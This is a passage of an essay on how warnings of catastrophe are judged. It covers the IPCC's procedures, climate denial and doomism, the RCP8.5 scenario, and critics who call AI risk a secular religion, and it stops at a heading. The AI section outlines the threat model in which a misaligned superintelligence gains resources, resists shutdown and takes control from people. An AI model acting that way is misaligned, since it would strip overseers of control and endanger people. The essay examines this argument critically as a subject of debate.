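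Few others who gave warnings fared as well. Pew found that Americans' confidence in scientists, which had fallen during the pandemic, recovered only slightly in 2024, to 76%. Trust in the CDC for vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% two years later, according to the health research group KFF. By then a new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had dismissed the agency's entire vaccine advisory committee, so some of those who lost trust were probably reacting to him rather than to the pandemic.

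Governments have drawn opposite conclusions. In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted a treaty on preparing for pandemics. The same month the American government cancelled its funding for a new pandemic influenza vaccine, and in January 2026 it left WHO.

The sceptics' record is no better than that of the people who issued the warnings. Wodarg, whose motion had been at least half right about 2009, told a large online audience in March 2020 that the coronavirus was another scare.

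## Assessment by a standing panel: climate science between denial and doom

Neustadt and Fineberg's inquest and the committee that Fineberg later chaired each judged one influenza alarm and then ended. Climate science has a permanent panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988. Every six or seven years the IPCC reviews published research on climate change, without doing any of its own, and states which claims the research supports and how strongly. Climate scientists have needed such a body because some critics call the danger a doomsday myth and others think it is certain and unstoppable.

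### How the panel arrives at a claim

One of the panel's central findings is its estimate of climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. A group of American scientists put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979, and the panel still gave that range in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C.

Like all the others, that finding began with an outline. IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that member governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected bureau nominate experts, who draft the outline at a scoping meeting and submit it to governments for approval. Prospective authors also need a nomination from a government or an accredited observer organisation. IAP, a network of science academies, advises them to go through their government. The bureau then chooses among the nominees. It chose more than 200 for the 2021 volume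 on physical science.

To estimate climate sensitivity, the panel compared evidence from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. Some of the newest models implied a sensitivity above 5°C. Several of these reproduced past temperatures poorly, so the panel did not simply adopt the models' range.

Outside experts and governments commented on the drafts. According to Live Science, each part of a report goes through three stages of drafting and review, and the panel publishes all the comments with the authors' replies. The 2021 volume drew about 78,000 comments.

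IPCC authors also had to say how sure they were, using words with fixed meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out two scales. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Likelihood is for findings to which the IPCC authors can attach a probability.

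| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The panel judged that climate sensitivity was "likely" between 2.5 and 4°C and "very likely" between 2 and 5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. If the panel uses "likely" properly, up to a third of the findings it calls likely will turn out to be false, and if none did, it would have been too cautious. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people reading the panel's sentences took "very likely" to mean well under 90%, and understood the term better when the number was printed beside it. Even sympathetic writers mix up the terms. ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) gives the lowest category as "extremely unlikely",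 but the panel uses that term for 0–5% and has a category below it.

Finally, governments approved the summary for policymakers. According to an author's account in ECO Magazine, delegates from the panel's 195 member governments go through every line, usually for five days and often for a sixth. They can change the wording, but the report's authors can refuse anything that contradicts the underlying chapters. Kari De Pryck, who observed the panel's sessions between 2014 and 2022, points out that governments shape a report from the decision to produce it onwards. They can also remove material from the summary, as they did in 2014 with charts that grouped countries' emissions by income.

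Line-by-line approval gives politicians some power to edit science, but it also produces evidence for a finding when governments with reason to reject it consent. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought hard against a sentence saying that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate", but the panel adopted it. Governments that depend on oil would be unlikely to let such a sentence through if their experts could refute it, so their consent is stronger evidence than another scientist's signature. Governments have since copied parts of the panel's design for an international scientific report on AI.

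### "The religion of choice for urban atheists"

In September 2003 Michael Crichton, whose novel *Prey* had alarmed nanotechnologists the year before, told an audience in San Francisco that environmentalism was a religion. *Remarks to the Commonwealth Club* (Crichton, 2003) compared it to Christianity point by point. In his account, unspoiled nature was Eden, pollution was the fall, organic food was the communion wafer, and a judgement day was coming for "energy sinners" unless they found salvation in sustainability. That December an admirer sent the speech to the White House budget office as a comment on its proposed rules for scientific peer review.

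These parallels concern only the content of the belief, and almost any account of damage and repair would fit them. A doctor tells the same story when she explains to a smoker that he was once healthy, has harmed his lungs and can still recover by quitting.

Crichton's better argument was that when the disasters environmentalists predicted did not happen, they predicted new ones, like the man on the pavement who "just changes his placard, sets a new doomsday date". He had a real example in Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. But Crichton did not examine any forecast of global warming. He only asserted that the evidence for warming was "far weaker than its proponents would ever admit", in a list of supposed facts that also included the harmlessness of second-hand smoke.

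Others have compared environmentalism to religion more kindly. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in 2008 that it was a worldwide secular religion with sound ethics. He objected only that some of its members had made the dangers of warming an article of faith. In 2009 a British judge ruled that an employee's belief in man-made climate change, and in the moral duties that followed from it, could have the same legal protection as a religious belief. The employer had argued that the belief could not be protected in this way because it was a scientific view.

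People can hold a scientific view religiously, so the answer to Crichton has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on what environmentalists are like. Some of it is much older than their movement. John Tyndall, whose quarrels with the clergy Gieryn studied, showed by experiment in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. If its concentration in the air rises from C<sub>0</sub> to C, then

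extra heating in watts per square metre = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C<sub>0</sub>),

so a doubling adds about 3.7 watts. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. A brighter Sun would warm both. Satellites and weather balloons have since recorded warming below and cooling above.

Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420, and the world was about 1.5°C warmer in 2024 than in the late nineteenth century. Several groups calculate the temperature record separately. Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted the existing records, founded one of these groups, Berkeley Earth, partly with money from a foundation run by the oil and chemicals billionaire Charles Koch. By 2012 he had concluded that the warming was real and that humans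 had caused almost all of it.

### Seventeen old projections

Crichton's complaint about failed predictions can also be tested directly. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compares 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with observed temperatures from each projection's publication to 2017. It counts a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two includes zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

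A projection can go wrong because its physics is wrong, or because people emit more or less than its authors assumed. To separate the two, the researchers also calculated

implied warming per doubling of CO<sub>2</sub> = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in heating).

Suppose a model assumed that human activity would add 0.6 watts of heating per square metre each decade, and projected 0.3°C of warming, but the real figures were 0.4 watts and 0.2°C. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the ratio of warming to heating was correct, at the equivalent of 1.85°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. The error therefore came from the assumed emissions rather than the physics. By this measure 14 of the 17 projections passed, including the middle scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988, which had overestimated the warming.

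One of the three failures was a 1971 model by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, which responded far too weakly to carbon dioxide. By 1975, Schneider had published on the problem again.

The 17 results are not independent, since three come from Hansen's 1988 paper alone, and wide confidence intervals make a test easier to pass. One of the four researchers, Gavin Schmidt, directs the institute where Hansen built his model. The second test also disregards errors in projected emissions, which matter to anyone planning a sea wall. But some projections overestimated warming and others underestimated it, whereas a movement exaggerating for effect would have mostly overestimated it. Axios' *Climate models got it right on projected temperature changes* (2019) presented the study as a rebuttal to conservatives who had long said the models were wrong.

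### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The panel itself has predicted a catastrophe by a specific date. In 2007 its volume on the impacts of climate change stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", if warming continued at the current rate. That would have required the ice to melt about 25 times as fast as it did in the late twentieth century.

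The claim came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. The magazine had it from an interview with an Indian glaciologist. The date may also have come partly from a 1996 study that gave the year 2350. Reviewers nearly caught the error. The Japanese government asked how certain the claim was and got no adequate answer. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist who worked on another volume of the same assessment, later said he had warned colleagues in 2006.

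In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper that questioned how fast the glaciers were retreating. Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, dismissed it as "voodoo science", a response rather like a prophet's defence of a predicted date. Glaciologists then traced the panel's claim to its sources, and in January 2010 the panel admitted that it rested on "poorly substantiated estimates". The correction took almost three years, whereas Marsden's colleagues had corrected his asteroid prediction within hours.

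The sentence appeared on one page of a regional chapter but not in the summary, so governments had not reviewed it line by line. The United Nations and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. That August, its committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that the process had worked well overall but needed stronger review editors, clearer rules for sources outside scientific journals and a policy on conflicts of interest. It also found that some statements in the impacts volume were labelled high confidence even though they were vague or had little evidence behind them.

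The panel adopted most of this. Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote their guidance partly in response, and IPCC (2011) records further decisions on review and approval made at a meeting in Kampala. The IPCC procedures now include an annex on the use of literature and a protocol for handling possible errors. The Himalayan glaciers are in fact shrinking, and glaciologists expect the mountains of High Asia to lose about a third of their ice by 2100 even if warming stops at 1.5°C.

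### Deep Adaptation and the end of humanity in 2026

Some people who accept that the climate is warming think the panel hides how bad things are. In July 2018 Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, published his paper "Deep Adaptation" online himself because a journal had asked for major revisions. Hundreds of thousands of people downloaded it. He argued that climate change would soon and inevitably make society collapse, and that people should prepare emotionally and practically. He told readers that they would fear "being violently killed before starving to death".

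Bendell relied partly on the possibility that warming seas would release a huge burst of methane from the Arctic seabed. In 2021 the panel judged it very unlikely that seabed methane would noticeably change the course of emissions this century. Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt had published a rebuttal in July 2020 that examined his paper's claims about methane and sea ice. They argued that nothing in climate science made collapse inevitable. All three wanted rapid cuts in emissions, so nobody could dismiss them as deniers. Bendell published a revised edition the same month, now presenting inevitable collapse as his belief, which is easier to defend.

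Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist from the University of Arizona, went further and gave dates. He had earlier predicted that an oil shortage would cause permanent blackouts from 2012. On New Zealand television in November 2016, he said he could not imagine a human being on Earth in ten years. In 2018 he predicted that there would be none by 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive in November 2026, when the ten years ended.

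McPherson collected feedbacks, meaning effects of warming that cause more warming, and treated a longer list as proof that the end would come sooner. In 2014 Scott Johnson, a science writer and geology teacher, checked McPherson's sources and found that McPherson had misread many of them. The climate scientist Michael Tobis wrote that McPherson was "a denialist, albeit of a different stripe", because he chose his evidence the way denialists do.

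Activists with far more influence have also exaggerated. Roger Hallam, a founder of the protest movement Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC in August 2019 that science predicted the death of six billion people this century. That would average 75 million deaths a year over 80 years, more than now die from all causes. Climate scientists who checked the claim for the website Climate Feedback, including Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution, knew of no study that supported it. The *Guardian* printed a similar claim that year, quoting the Earth scientist Johan Rockström as doubting that a world 4°C warmer could support a billion people. He had said eight billion, "or maybe even half of that", and the paper corrected the quotation six months later. Even the correct version was his opinion about how many people such a world could feed, not a forecast of deaths.

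Scientists had an easier task here than with Crichton because they could point to the panel's reports as a shared standard. An activist who says "listen to the science" can hardly reject those reports, but McPherson's followers could, on the grounds that a body controlled by governments would never admit the truth.

### Whether doom discourages people

Michael Mann, a climatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued that doomism serves the fossil-fuel industry, just as denial does, because people who think it is too late will not demand change. In surveys across many countries, people who thought that nobody could stop climate change were less willing to change their habits or pay to reduce it, which supports part of his argument. But the causation might also run the other way, if people who don't want to pay find it convenient to think that paying is useless.

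Experiments separate fear from hopelessness better, and their results are mixed. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team tested eleven short messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A frightening message increased information sharing on social media the most, but people who saw it planted fewer trees, which they did by completing a tedious on-screen task. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found in 2016 that good news about progress in cutting emissions made people less motivated to help. In Billet's survey, Americans who expected humans to bring about the end of the world soon supported more extreme action.

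The belief that nothing can help probably paralyses people, whereas fear does not reliably do so. A speaker who tries to frighten an audience into acting can easily instil that belief instead. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed.

### Erring on the side of least drama

A field that guards against exaggeration may understate the danger. The historians of science Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes, with two colleagues, argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and a researcher suffers more for raising a false alarm than for missing a real danger. Brysse and her colleagues found that assessments had underestimated several changes, including sea level rise and the loss of Arctic ice.

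The panel's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any future speeding up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel could not agree on how to estimate it. The panel disclosed the omission in the report, but many readers remembered only the numbers. The 2013 report included some of that effect, and the range rose to 26 to 82 centimetres.

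Brysse and her colleagues chose these cases rather than sampling the panel's findings at random, so the cases do not show a general bias. Temperature projections showed no such bias in the 17-model test. The pattern seems to appear mainly where the physics is hardest and the outcomes are worst, and there the panel's method encourages it. Authors must agree among themselves and then with 195 governments, so the wording most likely to survive is wording that does not alarm anyone enough to object.

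Leaving out an unlikely disaster can distort the total a good deal. Suppose there is a 95% chance that warming costs 5% of the world's income and a 5% chance that it costs 60%. The expected loss is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%,

and more than a third of it comes from the outcome that a cautious summary would omit.

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked whether climate change could cause the collapse of societies worldwide or even human extinction, a question they called "dangerously underexplored". Text searches of IPCC reports had shown that warming of 3°C or more got less attention than its likelihood deserved, and none of the panel's 14 special reports had dealt with catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues wanted a special report on the subject, as well as research on how famine, war, disease and financial crises could set one another off. They cite an estimate that the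 yearly chance of maize harvests falling by more than 10% in the four main producing regions is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C.

"Climate Endgame" uses apocalyptic language in places and names the "four horsemen" of Revelation, but Kemp and his ten co-authors set no date, said how uncertain they were and asked for research that could prove them wrong. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity, the same threshold that Chapman and Morrison had used for asteroids, and admitted that the figure was partly arbitrary. Their estimate of an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C looks too high, because it is hard to reconcile with the panel's judgement that sensitivity very likely lies between 2 and 5°C.

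Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes, but thought they already gave extreme scenarios too much attention. About half of the scenario mentions in the panel's recent volumes on impacts referred to the highest-emission pathways, which many specialists considered implausible. They also recalled that forecasts of catastrophe like Ehrlich's had encouraged several governments to adopt forced sterilisation and abortion.

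Kemp, Xu and colleagues replied that counting scenarios does not measure how much researchers have studied catastrophe. These scenarios describe only emissions, so hundreds of papers could use the highest one to estimate crop yields or river flows without asking whether a state would survive the result. They were right, but Burgess and his colleagues had also found a real fault. Kemp's group had itself used a high pathway, which assumed the world would still depend on coal in 2100, to estimate that two billion people could live in extreme heat by 2070. Researchers can neglect the worst consequences of 3°C of warming while paying too much attention to a world that burns five times as much coal.

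### The retirement of the worst case

The scenario at the centre of this dispute, RCP8.5, dates from 2011. Its name refers to 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre in 2100, and it assumed that annual carbon dioxide emissions would triple by then. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, write that its designers meant it as a worst case, at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy. Many researchers nevertheless called it "business as usual", and thousands of papers in the literature that the panel assesses used that label or a similar one. The panel could not rely on checking its reports against published work to catch this error, because the error was in that work.

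Researchers slowly corrected the misuse of the worst-case emissions scenario themselves. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for that scenario. In 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that scientists should stop presenting the worst case as the likeliest. In April 2026 Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the design of the next set of scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They left out emissions as high as the old worst case, which they said "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. They also called plausibility a subjective judgement, assigned no probabilities and acknowledged that the future might fall outside their range.

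Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model.

| Highest scenario | Published | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.1) |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | Late 2010s | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| High | 2026 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |

In the new "medium" scenario, which keeps the policies of 2025 in place, the world warms by 2.9°C, about 1.7°C less than under the old worst case. Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute only roughly 0.7°C of that difference to better policy and technology, and the rest to the fact that the old scenario was never likely.

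President Trump welcomed the change on 16 May 2026, writing that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Prater (2026) points out in *Factcheck* that the panel neither develops nor owns the scenarios and had made no such admission. A year earlier, Trump's government had made a narrower complaint in an executive order that accused federal agencies of using RCP8.5 misleadingly. That complaint had some basis, since the agencies had relied on the same literature as everyone else. Climate scientists had in effect given an opponent a valid example to cite, after colleagues had warned them about it for years.

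Researchers now disagree about whether the worst case has been ruled out. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* warns that more than 4°C of warming remains possible, partly because the climate may respond more strongly than the central estimate. In September 2026 Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the *New York Times* that current policies gave a 25% chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, called this a way to smuggle RCP8.5 back in. If the high scenario continues to 2150, its total emissions are about the same as those of RCP8.5 by 2100. But the designers chose the emissions after 2100 to explore how the planet would respond, and did not derive them from any model of energy or policy.

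Pielke is right about the status of those years, but he misreports the article when he says it puts the odds of 3°C this century at 75%. It gave about even odds for 2100 and 75% for 2150. Hausfather is right that warming doesn't stop in 2100, but his 25% holds only if the world follows the medium scenario for more than a century, and the scenario's designers warn against treating it as the most likely one.

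## The charge that AI risk is a secular religion

Climate scientists could answer Crichton with physics older than the environmental movement and a public temperature record. People who warn about AI have less evidence, because the machines they fear most do not exist yet. Their basic argument is that several companies are trying to build "superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, but engineers have no reliable way to give such a system the aims they intend, a problem that researchers call alignment. They argue that the system would probably try to gain resources and stop people from switching it off, whatever its aims, because both help with almost any aim. A capable enough system, they warn, might then take control away from people or kill them.

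Critics have called AI risk a secular religion for at least a decade, but they mean different things by it. Some point to the people who first had the ideas, and others to the story they contain, the comfort or money believers gain from them, or the long record of failed predictions. These arguments need separate answers, because one may be good even if the others are not.

### Where the ideas came from

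In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western engineers had spent a thousand years trying to recover the perfection Adam lost in Eden. He saw AI researchers who hoped to free the mind from the body as their heirs. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci developed the comparison in more detail. He identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses that reappear in popular books on robotics: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there.

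Geraci's main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Both complained that biological minds learn slowly and then die. They predicted that machines would soon become far more intelligent than people, and that people would escape death by copying their minds into machines. Moravec also expected future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) attributed such beliefs to the pervasive influence of Jewish and Christian ideas. He contrasted this influence with the situation in Japan, where Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and robots fitted easily into existing religious life.

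Geraci described people who looked forward to superintelligence, and he said his argument held whether or not their predictions were plausible. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, went a step further in 2023 by applying it to people who dread superintelligence as well. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a "bundle" of seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to overcome ageing and other human limits with technology, and extropians, singularitarians and cosmists add hopes for superintelligence and life in space. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

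According to Gebru and Torres, the ideas behind the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at all kinds of mental work, are rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. They think its racist and ableist attitudes carried over. Their project's page, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, uses this to explain why companies want to build AGI, which is a different question from whether AGI would be dangerous.

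Good evidence supports much of the family tree. Globaia, in a summary of the paper, places Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the Extropians of the 1990s. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought AI risk to a wide audience. Yudkowsky founded the rationalist forum LessWrong and became the best-known advocate of stopping AI development. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, calling Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start the company. It also reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic began with money from backers associated with effective altruism.

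Existential risk researchers give a similar account of their field's origins. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, write that a group of transhumanists first brought the field together around 2000 because they feared that uncontrolled AI would destroy both humanity and their hopes for it. Effective altruists later brought money and recruits, and researchers with other reasons for caring about extreme risks also joined. The anthology opens with a history of the field that Torres co-wrote.

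But the worry is older than the Extropians. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that once machines could think, we should expect them to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, complained to Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account ignores strands of AI's history that don't fit it. Noble could answer that Turing, Wiener and Good also grew up in a culture shaped by the Bible, but so did most Western critics of AI safety, so this background is no reason to doubt one side more than the other.

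In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objects to treating the seven movements as one creed. Brennan accepts that people in Silicon Valley share premises they seldom notice, such as that the human mind isn't unique and that the future will soon get strange. But Republicans and Democrats would also look much alike to a medieval peasant, since both believe in voting and equal laws, and an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Neither Brennan nor Torres is neutral, since Brennan still belongs to the community and Torres is a former transhumanist and self-described "ardent apostate". But Brennan's claim that members' views differ is easier to check, and the summary of Gebru and Torres's paper acknowledges that not everyone associated with the movements holds all of their views.

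### When origins matter

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, yet their methods work, and researchers now use them to measure racial discrimination. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists suspected him of trying to bring Genesis into cosmology. Whether he was right remained an open question until radio astronomers found the faint radiation that such a beginning should have left behind.

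The origins of a claim matter when people accept it on trust. Few of us can assess the technical arguments about AI, so we rely on what informed people think. Suppose five experts endorse a warning, and each endorsement is twice as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. If the experts reached their views independently, their endorsements together multiply the odds that the danger is real by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. If four of them adopted the first one's view, all five endorsements only double the odds. Many people in AI safety read the same few authors and attended the same meetings, so an outsider should give their agreement less weight than that of the same number of independent experts.

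A founder's history can also make a warning more credible. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, was good and that people should help bring it about. He had set up an institute to do so, but within a few years he concluded that superintelligence would probably be a disaster unless someone solved alignment first. We would expect an enthusiast to dismiss such a danger if he could, so his change of mind is better evidence than the same warning from a lifelong opponent of technology. It is not very strong evidence, because for years he also meant to build a safe superintelligence himself, and the danger gave him a reason why he should be the one to do it.

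Past enthusiasms also influence what people choose to study. Beard and Hobson note that researchers on existential risk still concentrate, perhaps too much, on technologies such as AI and biotechnology that many of them would like to see built. That is a reason to study the neglected dangers more closely, but it doesn't make the dangers they already study less real.

### Gods, judgement and hell

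In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) sets out six stages of most millenarian stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a period of suffering, a threat to human survival, rescue by a higher power and a utopia. In the AI version, people have frail bodies and limited minds, a prophet announces superintelligence, and workers lose their jobs. Humanity then faces destruction until a brilliant researcher solves alignment, after which everyone enjoys abundance and perhaps immortality. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

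The template fits too many things to support that conclusion. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, people would suffer, humanity would be at risk and engineers would have to save it. The story would match the template on most points even though the asteroid was real. Thelot also takes the hopes mostly from optimists and the fears mostly from pessimists. Some writers, including Bostrom, hold both, and in their case the resemblance is close.

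Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, looks for literal religious belief about AI in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He describes Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered for the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. Levandowski closed it in 2021, gave its remaining money, about $172,000, to a civil rights fund, and announced in 2023 that he was reviving it with a "couple thousand" followers. Epstein also describes Mormon transhumanists, whose leading theologian, Lincoln Cannon, told him that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are the same thing. These people do hold religious beliefs about AI, but they welcome AI.

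Epstein's best example from AI risk is Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might torture simulated copies of everyone who had known it was possible and failed to help create it. The threat would give people a reason to build it sooner, which would bring its benefits sooner. Only people who knew about the possibility would be at risk, just as in one version of Christian missionary teaching people who have never heard the message are safe from hell. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject, saying it had caused some readers psychological damage. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studied the forum, has compared the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is infinite.

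At least some readers were evidently frightened, so the parallel is not just a joke by outsiders. But Epstein ranks the Basilisk above Levandowski's church in size and influence without saying how many people believe in it. The usual case for AI risk also contains nothing like the Basilisk, since a misaligned system would not judge anyone. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a machine told to make paperclips uses up the Earth and everyone on it for their atoms, including the people who had warned about it.

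*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) also compares AI to a millenarian project, because AI researchers' ultimate goal, a machine equal to a person, always seems to lie in the future, like the Second Coming. That was a fair description of the field for most of its history. It fits less well now that people can use the machines and measure how fast they improve, since believers have had no such way to track the approach of a messiah.

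Still, a familiar plot may lead people to misjudge which dangers are likely. Beard and Hobson begin their anthology with the story of the flood, in which a single disaster comes from outside and one forewarned man survives. They think people still expect catastrophes to take that form, and pay less attention to slow ones that arise from ordinary faults in society. Some AI researchers expect a gradual loss of control, as companies and governments hand more decisions to machines because their competitors do. That makes a poorer story than a superintelligence that suddenly rebels, so it may get less attention than it deserves.

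### Moynihan: a real resemblance and a real risk

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas and visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts more of the comparison than most defenders of AI safety do. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he finds specific Christian precedents for current arguments. Medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished what God has chosen to do from the far wider range of what an all-powerful God could do, and worried about the latter. Moynihan sees the same distinction between a superintelligence aligned with human interests and one that is not. He also finds an old belief that perfecting the mind requires the end of ordinary humanity. The Greek words for perfection and end are closely related, and mystics from Eriugena to Eckhart described union with God as the obliteration of the human self.

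He denies that any of this refutes the danger, and explains why through a dispute between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was Christian hope for the end of history with God removed, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea. People had begun to think of history as their own work because the promised end kept failing to come. But Christianity had taught them to expect an answer to the question of where history was going, and they stretched the idea of progress to supply one. In Blumenberg's account, people can therefore use a sound idea to try to answer a question left over from religion that it cannot answer.

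Moynihan thinks the same has happened to existential risk. In a 2020 book, he argued that extinction is a distinctly modern idea. In an apocalypse, the moral order of the universe triumphs, whereas after an extinction the universe carries on without anyone to whom right and wrong matter. He still holds this view, but now says that writers on the subject, himself included, are tempted to fill gaps that religion left. His main example is the hope that an aligned superintelligence will provide a final, perfect answer to humanity's problems, and that people should then make this answer permanent. He wants instead to make the world "survivable rather than solved".

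Moynihan's distinction seems right. The argument that a capable machine might escape human control doesn't depend on a belief in utopia. But that belief makes a practical difference, because someone who expects a mistake to deprive humanity of trillions of happy lives across the galaxy may accept sacrifices that someone who only wants to avoid mass death would refuse. Moynihan works alongside people who study these risks and might be expected to defend their subject, but a reader can assess his distinction without relying on his word. A history of ideas can't establish how large the risk is, so his distinction leaves that question open.

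### What believers get out of it

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, argued in his 2016 talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" that belief in superintelligence offers atheists the comforts of faith, because they can imagine building a god instead of believing in an existing one. He added that the belief flatters programmers, since it implies that the fate of the universe depends on people with their skills. Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine robed strangers from a remote compound coming to the door with an argument nobody can fault. Most people would rightly consider who was making the argument as well as the argument itself.

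Others have added to the list of benefits. Epstein thinks that fear of death drives much of the interest in AI. Torres, who grew up in an evangelical church, has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" after they left it. Ryan Briggs, a political scientist, remarked in 2022 that effective altruists pledge part of their income, follow special diets, gather in large meetings and discuss key texts in small groups. The usual pledge is 10%, the same share as the traditional tithe.

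Brennan replies that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world, and that if this is enough to make a religion, "I'm all for religion". Political parties and environmental groups also hold meetings and have revered authors. The practices Briggs lists aren't specific to AI safety either. Effective altruists began their pledge in 2009 as a way to fight global poverty, and one reader told Briggs that the people most interested in alignment seemed the least interested in tithing and diets.

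A belief can give its holders meaning and still be true, as when doctors get status and a sense of purpose from believing that they cure people. The benefits are a problem if they would keep people believing even when the evidence went the other way. Someone whose job, friends and sense of importance all depend on AI being dangerous would lose a lot by concluding that it is safe, and may not look very hard for reasons to do so. The community does have internal disputes, at least about what to do, though someone who decided that there was no danger at all might feel less welcome. Brennan told Religion News Service of parties at which "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct".

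Besides comparing AI risk to a religion, Cegłowski attacked the argument itself. He pointed out, for instance, that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier. One can answer that Hawking could have hired somebody to do it, and that a machine could too. This dispute is about what intelligence can achieve, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the answer comforting.

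### Who profits

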